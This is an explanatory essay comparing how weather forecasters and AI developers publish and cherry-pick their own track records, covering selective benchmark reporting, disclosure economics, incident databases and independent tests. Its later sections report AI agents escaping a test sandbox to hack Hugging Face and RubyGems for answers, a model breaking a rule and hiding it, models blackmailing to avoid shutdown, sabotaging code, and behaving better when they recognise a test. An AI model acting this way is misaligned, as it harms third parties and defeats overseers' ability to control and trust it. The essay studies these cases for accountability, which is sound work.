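### The D-Day forecast

In 1944 Krick headed the weather section of the US Strategic Air Forces in Europe. His team and two British ones had to advise General Eisenhower on when to land troops in Normandy. The landings needed low tides and calm, clear weather, and the first suitable tides were on June 5, 6 and 7. Group Captain James Stagg had to combine the three teams' forecasts into one piece of advice.

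According to Burroughs, the Americans predicted better conditions than the British did for all three days. By late on June 3 the weather was getting worse, and early the next morning Stagg advised that June 5 would be too stormy. Eisenhower postponed the invasion by a day. By early on June 5 all the forecasters agreed that the storm would ease by the next morning, and the landings went ahead on June 6. Krick later claimed credit, which annoyed many British meteorologists. Victor Boesen, who wrote a sympathetic book about Krick, wrote that "Ike's decision to invade was based on Krick's forecast."

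The two sides were partly arguing about which day to count. A forecaster who predicts good weather for three days in a row can claim credit for whichever day turns out well. According to Burroughs, the American forecast was wrong about June 5, when a landing could have been disastrous. It was right about June 6, but the British agreed with it by the time Eisenhower made his final decision.

One invasion could not show which team was better. That would take a long series of each team's own forecasts, recorded before Stagg combined them. Burroughs says that, on the evidence available at the time, Krick's forecasts did less well than the more cautious British ones, though he gives no figures. He also credits Krick's enthusiasm with pushing the British, who thought anything beyond 48 hours was a lottery, to attempt the five-day forecast that Eisenhower needed.

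Krick forecast by looking for similar weather in the previous 40 years, and the storm of early June was quite unlike anything seen in that period. Anyone who knew this had good reason to distrust his forecast that week, even without a record of his results and however well he did in ordinary weather. Similarly, outsiders who know that a developer built its AI safeguard from examples of past attacks can doubt how it will handle a new kind.

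### The BBC Weather Test

In April 2009 the Met Office forecast that the British summer was likely to be warmer than average, with average or below-average rainfall. This became known as the "barbecue summer" forecast, but the summer was wet. Roger Harrabin, a BBC environment journalist, then looked for figures comparing forecasters, but said in *Harrabin's Notes* that no long-term public comparison existed. He recruited the Royal Meteorological Society, the Royal Statistical Society and the Royal Astronomical Society to help design one covering forecasts for a day, a week, a month and a season ahead.

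Hudson (2010), a BBC weather presenter who had worked for the Met Office, welcomed the plan in *Which long range forecast do you trust?* and pointed out that forecasters often checked their own forecasts. Harrabin expected to agree the rules in a few weeks, but a year later, on March 28, 2011, he told BBC Radio 4 (2011) that the work so far might be "just the start of it". The organisers discussed draft rules at a public meeting that evening, and the BBC Weather Test (2011) invited comments on them until May 16.

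Vague wording was an obvious obstacle to testing. Positive Weather Solutions, a private company, had just made a seasonal forecast that one newspaper headline summed up as "brolly and sunblock". The *Telegraph* reported a "barbecue August", while the *Mail* reported dreadful weather. Harrabin asked how anyone could compare a phrase like "brolly and sunblock" with another forecaster's prediction.

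The organisers also argued about whether to test probabilities. Little Ship Club's *BBC weather test*, an article for sailors, reported that the steering group wanted to test probability forecasts, but the BBC broadcast only plain forecasts because it "does not believe the public is ready for percentage likelihoods". Testing probabilities would not have covered what BBC viewers heard, while testing plain forecasts would have treated "rain" as the same prediction whether the forecaster was 55% or 95% sure.

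The steering group devised a system in which forecasters placed notional tokens on outcomes for different parts of a forecast, such as temperature and rainfall, so that they could hedge on difficult days. Such a system needs a proper scoring rule, which rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they actually believe. If the score were the number of tokens on the correct outcome, a forecaster who thought rain 60% likely would do best by putting every token on rain.

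The group proposed checking daily forecasts against the weather station at Heathrow Airport, but some people at the public meeting objected that the site had "too much concrete". A site warmed by concrete can still be fair if every competitor knows about it and forecasts for that exact spot. It would be unfair to someone who forecast for all of London, just as checking the almanac's regional forecasts in Topeka made them look too cold. AI developers face a similar objection when they test a model in a simulated workplace but people use it somewhere quite different.

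Others at the meeting wanted practical advice and cared more about usefulness than accuracy. A forecast can be accurate without being useful, since knowing the exact temperature doesn't help someone who only wants to know whether to take an umbrella. But usefulness depends on the user, so a single league table could not measure it for everybody.

Seasonal forecasts were the hardest to test. In October 2010 the Met Office privately told the government there was a 40% chance of a cold start to winter, a 30% chance of an average start and a 30% chance of a mild one. Harrabin obtained the forecast under freedom of information law. Critics called it fence-sitting, while the Met Office pointed to its summary, which warned of an increased risk of cold. If the organisers had turned these probabilities into a plain forecast of "cold", the Met Office would have expected it to be wrong 60% of the time.

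Scoring the probabilities would have been fairer but very slow. Suppose that one winter in three normally starts cold, and that the Met Office correctly gave a 40% chance every year. It would take about 200 winters for the share of cold starts to be two standard errors above one third, a common threshold for ruling out luck. Harrabin's planned test of several years could expose a forecaster who was often confident and wrong, but it could not show that such a cautious seasonal forecast was worth having.

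The choice of judge also drew objections. *The sins of Harrabin* (2012), a February 2012 post on EU Referendum, a blog hostile to Harrabin, relayed a *Mail on Sunday* report that seven of the eight forecasters and other bodies invited had not agreed to take part. According to the report, two of them said Harrabin's close links to green groups had undermined the study's credibility. The blog added that he was too sympathetic to the Met Office to assess it independently.

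These complaints were about a journalist, and statisticians could have calculated the scores without him. But forecasters may also have worried about how the BBC would report the results. The blog gave reasons for only two of the seven, and some of the others may still have been undecided.

### Why forecasters decline tests

An established forecaster has a reputation to lose, and Harrabin said this made the Met Office "a bit nervous" about taking part. The Met Office had already stopped publishing seasonal forecasts after ridicule over its summer forecast, though it still prepared them for the government.

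Less established forecasters could get publicity without being tested. Monbiot (2012), in *Polar Opposites*, complained that newspapers mocked the Met Office's errors but ignored those of the private companies they quoted. In 2010 Positive Weather Solutions had predicted stifling heat and "possibly the warmest UK summer on record", but the summer was unremarkable. The company still boasted of making the front page of the *Daily Express* thirteen times. It admitted to Monbiot that nobody had independently audited its forecasts and that its website kept no record of them. His article was a polemic against newspapers that rejected climate science, but these admissions are informative whatever his motive. A poor test score could have put the company's publicity at risk.

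Even a good forecaster can reasonably fear a short test. Suppose two companies predict whether each season will be below normal, normal or above normal, and one is right 50% of the time and the other 40%. After three years, or 12 seasons, the weaker company has about a one-in-four chance of finishing ahead. The better company might then spend years explaining an unlucky result. A longer test would reduce this risk but delay any benefit from taking part.

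Keeping a method secret is a weaker reason to refuse testing, since the scorer needs only the forecasts. A company may reasonably refuse to give away predictions that its clients pay for, but it could leave sealed copies with a third party to open after the forecast dates. A forecaster whom most scientists distrust may even gain from a test, as Corbyn did from Wheeler's favourable study of his gale forecasts.

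The organisers of the BBC test tried to discourage companies from refusing to take part. Hudson understood that they would publish the names of those that declined and let the public draw its own conclusions. This can work when most competitors accept, because people will suspect that the few who refuse expect to do badly. It works much less well when seven out of eight have not agreed, because each can point to the others and the public learns little about any one of them.

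AI developers also have to consider that openness can bring more scrutiny. In his letters, Rep. Casar pressed Anthropic for more detail about incidents it had already partly disclosed. A developer that kept quiet about a similar incident might never have received a letter. Naming those who refuse could put more pressure on AI developers than it did on British weather forecasters, because so few companies build the most capable models that a single refusal would stand out.

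## Records that forecasters and AI developers publish about themselves

Suppose 32 people each guess the results of five coin tosses. A person picked before the tosses has a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of getting all five right, but the chance that at least one of the 32 will is 64%. If only people with perfect records advertise, the public never sees the other guesses. A customer who checked an advertisement would find that it was true. To judge whether the record could easily be luck, the customer would also need to know how many people guessed.

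A single company can do the same thing by making 32 sets of predictions, or running 32 tests, and publishing the best. Nese's students avoided this problem with AccuWeather by collecting every forecast themselves. A company that publishes its own record can choose which predictions to count, how to score them, which rival to compare itself with and which dates to include.

### Forecasters who became known for their successes

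Customers sometimes pick out a forecaster's successes themselves. Patrick Murphy, an Irishman living in London, published an almanac with a forecast for every day of 1838. For January 20 he wrote, "Fair, and probably the lowest degree of winter temperature." That day was one of the coldest on record in southern England. Crowds besieged the booksellers, according to Carroll's article for London's Science Museum, *The Man With The Weather Eye*. The Irish Times' *Murphy's law* reports that the almanac went through 45 editions and made Murphy £3,000. Over the whole year, his forecasts were partly right on 168 days and entirely wrong on 197.

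Being partly right 46% of the time is a poor result, especially since a word like "fair" will often be partly right by chance. The famous forecast is also less impressive than it looks, because if 90 almanac makers each picked a day at random from the 90 days of winter, one of them on average would pick the coldest. Murphy was neither the first nor the last to attempt daily forecasts for a year ahead, according to The Irish Times' *Murphy the Englishman's fame and fall*. Carroll writes that Murphy relied on the influence of the planets and the moon, but nobody knows how he turned this into a forecast for a particular day.

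Murphy printed all his forecasts in advance, so any buyer could compare them with the weather and see which had failed. University of London's *Patrick Murphy (1782–1847) The Weather Almanac for the Year 1838* describes a copy in which an unknown reader did this. But most people bought the almanac because of his forecast for one day in January, before there was much of a record to check.

Later forecasters could leave out their failures altogether. Positive Weather Solutions kept no record of its forecasts on its website. Monbiot wrote in Dawn's *Not a sleighbell winter* (2012) that the company and a British competitor, Exacta Weather, "seem to publish only positive results". Exacta had predicted a "severely cold and snowy winter". The autumn was the second warmest on record and December was slightly warmer than average, but Exacta told readers that it had correctly forecast strong winds.

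Monbiot was writing in early January, so the forecast of a cold winter could still have come true. But a seasonal forecast usually contains several predictions. If a forecaster makes ten predictions and each has an even chance of coming true, the chance that all ten fail is less than one in a thousand, so the forecaster will nearly always have a success to announce.

Forecasters can also make a failed prediction look successful by rewording it. In autumn 2013 James Madden of Exacta told the *Daily Express* to expect "copious snow for many parts". Jonathan Powell, who had run Positive Weather Solutions and now ran Vantage Weather Services, warned that the winter could be the worst for decades. Most of Britain then had no snow and one of the mildest winters on record, according to *Weather wars at the Met Office* (Usborne, 2014). In February the newspaper still celebrated its winter predictions,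 and Powell claimed to have predicted all along "a wild winter with very high precipitation", which could describe a rainy winter as well as a snowy one.

Powell and Madden also criticised the Met Office, which had leaned slightly towards a dry winter. It had put the chance of the driest of five categories at about 25% and the chance of the wettest at about 15%. If each category normally occurs one year in five, an outsider can score this forecast against climatology. The forecast would have scored slightly worse than climatology if the winter was in the wettest category. An outsider can't score "a potentially paralysing winter" this way, because the phrase gives no probability.

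### Accuracy studies by weather companies

AccuWeather keeps a much more systematic record. AccuWeather (2025) says it has compared its forecasts with those of the National Weather Service every day since January 1, 1988. The company ran the study itself and chose the measure (the error in the next day's high and low temperatures) and the only site (Washington, D.C.). It says it chose temperature because the National Weather Service also measures the accuracy of its temperature forecasts, and Washington because the service has its headquarters nearby and should forecast best there.

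In June 2025 AccuWeather's average error was 1.50°F, compared with 1.85°F for the National Weather Service and 1.90°F for an automated computer forecast. AccuWeather described its forecasts as 23.3% more accurate than the service's, a figure it got by dividing the 0.35°F difference by its own error. The usual measure of skill divides by the error of the reference forecast, in this case the service's, which gives 18.9%. AccuWeather's announcement also lists the figure for the whole study as 16.1% in one place and 18.1% in another, without explanation.

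AccuWeather says it has beaten the National Weather Service in each of the past 156 months. Luck cannot plausibly explain that, but a difference in timing might explain some of it. A forecaster who waits a few hours has newer observations, and the announcement does not give the time of day each forecast was made. Using one measure for 38 years is a strength, because the company cannot switch measures after a bad month. But nobody outside the company knows whether it ran similar comparisons in other cities and left them unpublished.

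An outsider can look up the temperatures, which come from the National Weather Service. The 38-year figure is harder to check because AccuWeather's announcement does not link to an archive of its past forecasts. Anyone could repeat the comparison from now on by saving both forecasts every day. Even if confirmed, the result would apply only to the next day's temperature in one city, not to the longer range at which AccuWeather failed Nese's test.

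The Weather Company calls itself "the world's most accurate forecaster" in its marketing brochure *All forecasts are not created equal* (2025), citing a study by another firm, ForecastWatch. The study covered 25 forecast providers, including The Weather Company's rival AccuWeather, from 2021 to 2024. It used more than 600 million forecasts and 84 measures of temperature, rain, cloud and wind. The Weather Company discloses in the brochure's footnotes that it commissioned the study, but not who chose the measures.

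This is a much broader test than AccuWeather's, and a separate firm did the scoring. But the main claim, that The Weather Company is nearly four times as likely to be the most accurate as its closest competitor, is based only on how often each company came first, regardless of the size of the errors. If one company beat another by 0.01 of a degree on 80 of 100 measures of temperature error and lost by a whole degree on the other 20, it would come first four times as often, but its average error would be about 0.19 of a degree larger.

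Readers can follow the brochure's link to the ForecastWatch report and check the count of first places. They would also need the forecasts to recalculate the errors. Paying for a study doesn't make it wrong, but a company is unlikely to advertise a study in which it came third. Outsiders would learn more if ForecastWatch had agreed in advance to publish the results regardless of who won.

### What AI developers include in their safety reports

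Researchers have counted what AI developers disclose about their models. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they had made public. The average score was about 41, and scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. The companies were much more willing to publish tests of what their models could do than tests of the risks:

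| Type of test | Companies that published results | Companies that released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 | 2 |
| Risks | 4 | 1 |
| Effectiveness of safeguards | 3 | 0 |

The four companies that reported risk tests when they released their models were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their capability tests, so outsiders could not tell how much of a high score might come from memory. Wan and colleagues suggest that the gap in the table exists because good capability results help sell a model, while published risks may help someone sue the company.

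The average was 58 a year earlier, but much of the fall may come from a harder test. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only nine had stayed the same. The group of companies also changed. Even so, Wan and colleagues found cases where a company had stopped disclosing something it used to disclose.

The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven prepared their own reports, down from 14 the year before. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said this kind of transparency did not suit a business that sells to other companies, and a third said its team was too busy. The researchers assembled reports for six companies that had not submitted one, including Anthropic and xAI. All 13 companies could then challenge their scores, and their challenges raised the average by almost ten points. A low score can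 therefore partly reflect how little effort a company put into answering.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, graded what companies do as well as what they disclose. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gave seven experts evidence on nine companies, organised under 37 indicators. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey. xAI did not, for the first time since the first edition.

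Two of the 37 indicators partly measure a company's relationship with the institute or agreement with its views. One records whether the company answered the survey, and the other whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The experts could decide how much weight to give each indicator, so readers can't work out how much these two affected the grades. The assessment also relies on records that companies publish about themselves, so it has the same gaps as those records. The institute says it could not independently check the companies' claims and had to assume that official reports were truthful.

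Wider surveys have found the same imbalance. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 model cards, short documents that each describe a model. More than 90% of the cards covered the technical categories, but often fewer than half covered the categories most important for safety. Disclosure is probably worse overall, because the survey leaves out models that have no card.

Reports on a model may also miss risks that arise when a company builds a product around it. *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, from the University of Cambridge, describes a survey of AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Only four agents had their own system cards. The researchers found no public information for 198 of the 1,350 items they looked for, mostly items about safety and how agents interact with other systems. Leon Staufer, who led the work,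 said many developers "tick the AI safety box" by reporting on the underlying model.

All these surveys count disclosures, which doesn't measure how good the disclosed tests are. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard summaries of AI tests, warns that developers may present a high score for completeness as proof of good testing. A developer that fully describes a poor test could score higher than a careful developer that withholds details of a biological weapons test.

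### Missing and late reports

Developers have released some models without a safety report. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model. About two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not published a safety report for it. Critics said this broke a promise Google made at the White House in 2023 to publish reports for major new models, as well as commitments it made at an international summit.

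According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Google's stated policy in July was to publish one detailed technical report for each family of models, with the next due after the 2.5 series became generally available. By that month, Google had published a 17-page model card, with about eight pages on the most severe risks and half a page on tests by outsiders. Another developer's 22-page technical report had nothing on safety tests.

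OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson explained that it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. The developer decides which models count as frontier models and when a model is generally available, so it can also decide when its promise to publish applies. Exempting less advanced models may still have been sensible, since a company that releases many small updates could otherwise have to write many nearly identical reports.

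A late report is less useful even if it is complete. People outside the company cannot use it to decide whether to adopt the model at launch, and the developer has more time to choose which tests to include after seeing the results.

### Choosing favourable benchmarks and runs

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models. Developers usually choose which benchmark results to announce. *GardenBench* (2026) points out that they can publish only a model's good results, and that outside researchers have sometimes measured lower scores than the developers reported.

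AI developers can also use different versions of a model for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" in this way. Every score could then be real even though no single model, including the one a customer gets, had achieved all of them.

The same paper describes OpenAI's use of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, to promote its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's creation and agreed with its maker to keep their partnership secret until o3's release. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train the model on the problems. Readers would have wanted to know about the funding when deciding how far to trust the result, although these facts do not show that the score was inflated.

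Repeating a test and publishing only the best result can make a safeguard look much better than it is. Suppose a filter lets through 5% of attacks, and its developer tests it ten times with 200 new attacks each time. If the developer publishes only the run with the fewest failures, the published failure rate will average about 2.8%. Readers who have all ten runs can combine them into one test of 2,000 attacks, which will usually give a failure rate close to 5%.

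Selective reporting may be less common for benchmarks than these cases suggest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared nine benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with ten on which they had not. If developers tuned their models for the first group or published results selectively, the models should look more capable on those nine benchmarks. The study found no statistically significant evidence that they did.

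This is useful evidence against a large effect across the industry, but with only 19 benchmarks, the study could easily have missed a small effect. It also counted a benchmark as published if any leading developer had reported a result on it even once, so it could not rule out selective reporting by a particular company. The study was about capabilities, and a developer that reports its mathematics scores fairly may still leave out an embarrassing safety test.

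### Whether silence is bad news

Outsiders may be able to learn from what a developer leaves out. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that buyers should treat a seller's silence about quality as a sign of poor quality. The argument assumes that the seller knows the quality, that buyers know that the seller knows it, and that the seller can disclose it for free but cannot lie about it.

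Suppose each developer has a safety score between 0 and 100, with every score equally likely. If none of them publishes its score, outsiders will assume an average of 50, so any developer scoring above 50 gains by publishing. Once those developers have published, the silent ones have scores between 0 and 50, and outsiders assume an average of 25. Developers scoring above 25 now gain by publishing, which lowers the assumed average for the rest to 12.5. This continues until every developer with a score above 0 has published.

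Only four of the 13 AI companies in the transparency index published their risk tests when they released their models, which suggests that not all developers will publish them unless a law requires it.

One possible reason is that publishing can hurt a developer. Suppose it does as much harm as losing 10 points of the developer's score. Developers with scores below 20 will then keep quiet, because the silent developers' average score is 10 and a developer with exactly 20 is left with 10 whether it publishes or not. If the harm equals 50 points or more, nobody publishes and outsiders learn nothing from silence. Publishing can expose AI developers to lawsuits, reveal their trade secrets and help people misuse a model. It can also bring extra scrutiny, as it did for Anthropic after it disclosed its hacking incidents. These harms differ between companies. IBM reported spending about $10 million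 on its model, so it may have had less to lose from openness than a company with a much larger investment.

Another reason, which Ronald Dye analysed in 1985, is that outsiders may not know whether a seller has any information to disclose. In the AI example, suppose half of developers have not run the test, so they have nothing to publish, and that they would score 50 on average if they ran it. A developer that ran the test and did badly can keep quiet, and outsiders can't distinguish it from the developers that never ran the test.

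We can work out the score *t* below which a tested developer stays silent. It must equal the average score of all the silent developers, because that is what outsiders will assume about anyone who says nothing. If *u* is the share of developers that have not run the test:

*t* = [50*u* + (1 − *u*)(*t*/100)(*t*/2)] / [*u* + (1 − *u*)(*t*/100)]

The numerator adds up the scores of the untested developers and of the tested ones that hide a result below *t*. The denominator is the share of developers that stay silent. When *u* is one half, *t* is about 41, so any tested developer with a lower score can hide it, and outsiders will treat that developer as if it had scored 41.

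Even a little uncertainty about whether a developer has run the test helps a developer with a bad result. If one developer in ten has not run the test, *t* is still about 24, and about 68% of the silent developers are hiding a bad result, compared with about 29% when half have not run it. Silence is therefore more suspicious when outsiders know that nearly every developer runs the test.

Outsiders can ask developers to say whether they ran a specific test. A developer that has to answer cannot withhold the result and appear not to have run the test. Outsiders can then treat a withheld result as bad news, unless publishing even a good result would harm the developer. A developer could still avoid the problem by not testing, so outsiders should not reward a company for having nothing to report.

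Grossman and Milgrom's argument also depends on people reacting when a developer withholds information. If customers choose a model for its coding ability and never ask about its risk tests, the developer won't lose them by leaving out a bad result. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) observes that developers increasingly share information privately, so a company that doesn't publish a result may still have shared it with a government or a business partner.

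In *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, Samadi (2026) proposes that an auditor rate how well a public document supports a safety claim in eight categories, each from 0 to 4. Missing information gets little or no credit, even if the developer may have done the work privately. Redacted information can get partial credit if the developer explains what it removed and why. The auditor rates confidence in the evidence separately, so that a well-written report based mainly on secret tests isn't mistaken for proof.

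This rule gives developers a reason to mark their omissions, but it still relies on their honesty, because any of them could cite security to hide an embarrassing result. Wan and colleagues found that security explains less secrecy than developers sometimes suggest. Anthropic and Google had cited security to justify withholding other information, yet both disclosed enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn a point for that disclosure.

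### How to make a self-published record informative

A developer can make its record much more informative by announcing its tests before running them. The announcement should say which model the developer will test, how many times, and what result would change its conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that reporting on these evaluations varied considerably between companies. It asks developers to publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a substantial increase in chemical or biological risk. The request leaves room for judgement, because no short list can anticipate everything specialists might notice, but a developer that departed from its list would have to explain why.

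Announcing a test in detail could help a developer, or a model, prepare for it. The developer can avoid this by publishing a digital fingerprint of the test file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The developer can later show the file to an auditor, who can confirm that it matches the code. But fingerprints alone do not prevent selective reporting, because someone could publish fingerprints of 32 different predictions and later reveal only the one that came true.

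The developer therefore also needs to list every result, including those from failed, abandoned and repeated tests. If a result is too dangerous to publish, the developer can still list the test and explain why the result is withheld. AccuWeather could similarly publish its daily forecasts since 1988 alongside the monthly averages. Anyone could then check the 16.1% and 18.1% figures, or try a different measure.

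Developers also need to date changes to their tests and safeguards so that readers can tell which results came before each change. Running the old and new tests on the same model would show how much of any difference in results came from the test. For the transparency index, also scoring the 2025 disclosures on the 2024 questions would have more clearly separated a real decline from the effect of a harder test.

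Similarly, outsiders can notice that a developer has weakened or dropped a promise only if they can still read the earlier version. The 2026 AI Safety Index reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had done this with pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the report as a sign that voluntary safety commitments were eroding before governments had a lasting alternative.

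## What outsiders can observe of AI systems in use

Nese's students could rebuild AccuWeather's record without the company's help because the forecasts and the weather were both public. Outsiders can rebuild only part of an AI developer's record. Some collect reports of harm, others test the models that companies sell, and former employees sometimes describe what they saw. How much outsiders can learn from this evidence depends on whether a safety claim is about a model's abilities, its safeguards, its tendencies or the company's compliance with its own policy.

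### Incident databases

An incident database is a public list of occasions when an AI system caused harm or nearly did. A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database, where anyone can submit a report and editors decide whether to add it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that uses software to find incidents in the news. Both depend heavily on what journalists and researchers publish.

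An event reaches these lists only if somebody notices it, realises that an AI system caused it and says so publicly. In May 2026, people noticed an attack on RubyGems, a site where programmers share software, but did not realise that an AI system had caused it. More than 2,000 packages of code arrived within two days, and the site's staff stopped new sign-ups for four days. Security companies named the attack but could not work out its purpose, because the packages were collecting UK local government documents that anyone could read. A count of AI incidents made that summer would have left the attack out, because it was only four months later that Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, traced the packages to AI agents working inside OpenAI.

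Comparing two incident databases gives a rough estimate of how many incidents both have missed. Suppose one lists 60 incidents from one year, the other lists 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second database then lists half of the first one's incidents. If it also lists half of all incidents, the total is 100, and 20 are on neither list. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. But the method assumes that the two databases collect incidents independently. If both rely on the news, a famous incident will probably be on both lists and an obscure one on neither, so the true total is likely to be higher than the estimate.

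Outsiders rarely know how much work each model has done, so even a complete list of incidents would not give them a failure rate. A developer with 50 incidents may be safer than one with 10 if its models do a hundred times as much work.

One well-documented incident can disprove a claim that a safeguard always works, that a model never behaves in a certain way, or that it lacks a certain ability. The absence of recorded incidents is much weaker evidence that such a claim is true. Incident databases show how long a company took to tell the people affected, but little else about whether it followed its own policy.

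### What OpenAI said about its agents, and what outsiders found

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models on July 20 and announced this the next day. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when they escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

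In an update on July 28, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its review so far had "not identified any other activity at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face break-in. The company also reported "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed login details on other services, and said it would keep notifying their owners.

More activity came to light over the next two months:

| Activity by OpenAI's agents | When it happened | When OpenAI's role became public | Who found it |
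|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of packages at RubyGems | May 11–12 | September 11 | Outside researchers |
| Probing of Hugging Face from two hijacked accounts | From May 13 | Partly in August, more fully in September | OpenAI reported one part; an outside researcher found more |
| Access to a New South Wales government website | June | October 2 | OpenAI |

Kitts and colleagues worked almost entirely from the packages, which were public. Hundreds had "oai" in their names, and fifteen listed "oai" as their author. Anyone could have typed those letters, so the names alone are weak evidence of a link to OpenAI. Willison (2026), a programmer who discussed the findings in a blog post, was more persuaded by the files that the packages fetched, which resembled those fetched by agents that had been editing disused wikis. OpenAI had confirmed that the wiki agents were its own. The researchers could not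 see the agents' written reasoning, so they did not know why the agents chose this approach or whether an attempt to steal users' access keys had succeeded.

Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found the earlier probing of Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, the agents used the hijacked accounts to send unusually formatted files to the company's servers. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought this looked like a search for weaknesses, but found no sign that it led to a breach or was part of the July break-in.

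OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had disclosed the May 13 event in its August incident report and had privately told Hugging Face about the newly found activity. He said it was "committed to transparency about these issues". *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the agents' tasks were benign. This fits the researchers' finding that the agents were looking up public documents. But benign tasks make the incident more worrying as evidence of the models' tendencies, because the models seem to have used an attack to complete ordinary research, whereas at Hugging Face they were taking a test that asked them to hack something.

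This does not prove that OpenAI's July statement was false. The company had said only what its review had identified so far, and nobody has shown that the RubyGems attack was as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. But a reader who used the statement to judge how much the agents had done would have been badly misled. Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026) reports that by October 1, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. That category is wider than the "small number of cases", so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

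Willison thought OpenAI failed to tell RubyGems either because it could not find the attack in its own logs or because it knew and kept quiet. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised their AI was responsible only after outsiders found it. This is plausible given the size of the task. OpenAI was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data (50 million gigabytes), at a cost of more than $500,000 a day according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), and it found the June access to the New South Wales website only on September 29. If the first explanation is right, OpenAI's "not identified" in July was honest but uninformative, because most of the searching was still to come.

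### Independent tests of public models

Anyone with access to a public model can test it by giving it a task, without waiting for an incident. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a test of Google's Gemini 3 in an agent from an official tutorial, where one of the agent's tools returned something unexpected. In its written reasoning, the model identified a clear rule in its instructions and refusal as a way to comply, but it broke the rule and hid this from the user.

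A commenter on *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* thought that confusing instructions explained some of the behaviour. In one version of the test, the instructions told the model to have a tool write code for a calculation, which is different from running the code and returning an answer. The commenter tried to repeat the test but had to use Gemini 3 Pro's successor, because Google had already withdrawn Gemini 3 Pro. Sceptics may therefore be unable to run an old AI model, even though they can still check an old almanac's forecasts.

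Outside tests are good at showing that a model has an ability but worse at showing that it lacks one, because a better test might bring the ability out. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark that measures it did not exist yet.

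Tests can also show that a safeguard fails, or that a model has a worrying tendency in some situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which leading models, acting as agents, sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Two of its authors work at Anthropic, so the study is not fully independent of AI developers. Such cases show that a model can behave badly, but not how often it does so for ordinary customers.

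A public model also comes with safeguards that the developer may switch off for its own work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI measured how often a model would try to compromise computer systems during the same hacking test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that this rate can fall by more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

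Suppose a model does this in 1% of runs without those additions and in 0.01% of runs with them. An outsider who tried the public version 300 times would have a 97% chance of seeing nothing. By the rule of three, the outsider could then conclude only that the public version's rate was probably below 1%, and could infer very little about what the model does inside the company without the additions. Outside tests can check a developer's claims about its public product, but they usually cannot show whether the developer followed its own policy in deciding to release it.

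### Models that recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to ordinary use if the model can tell the two apart. In earlier experiments, published in 2025, Lynch and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an employee to avoid being shut down. It did so in about 55% of the runs where its output described the situation as real, but in only 6.5% of those where its output described the situation as a test. The gap is large, but the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, so it does not prove that recognising the test caused the better behaviour.

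If a model can recognise tests, even accurately reported results could be very misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves 6.5% of the time when it recognises a test and 55% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 80% of tests and never mistakes real work for a test, it will misbehave in about 16% of tests (0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 55%) but in 55% of comparable real situations.

Thinking about a test can also make a model behave worse. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had read about the hacking benchmark online and concluded that the grader would check how they got the answer as well as whether it was correct. Because of this, many kept attacking Hugging Face even though most already had the correct answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check how they got the answer, so the extra attacks did not help them.

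Developers know that models may recognise when they are being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed in them. Outsiders can look for signs of recognition in what a model writes, but a model may notice a test without mentioning it.

### Why a cleaner record may not mean safer behaviour

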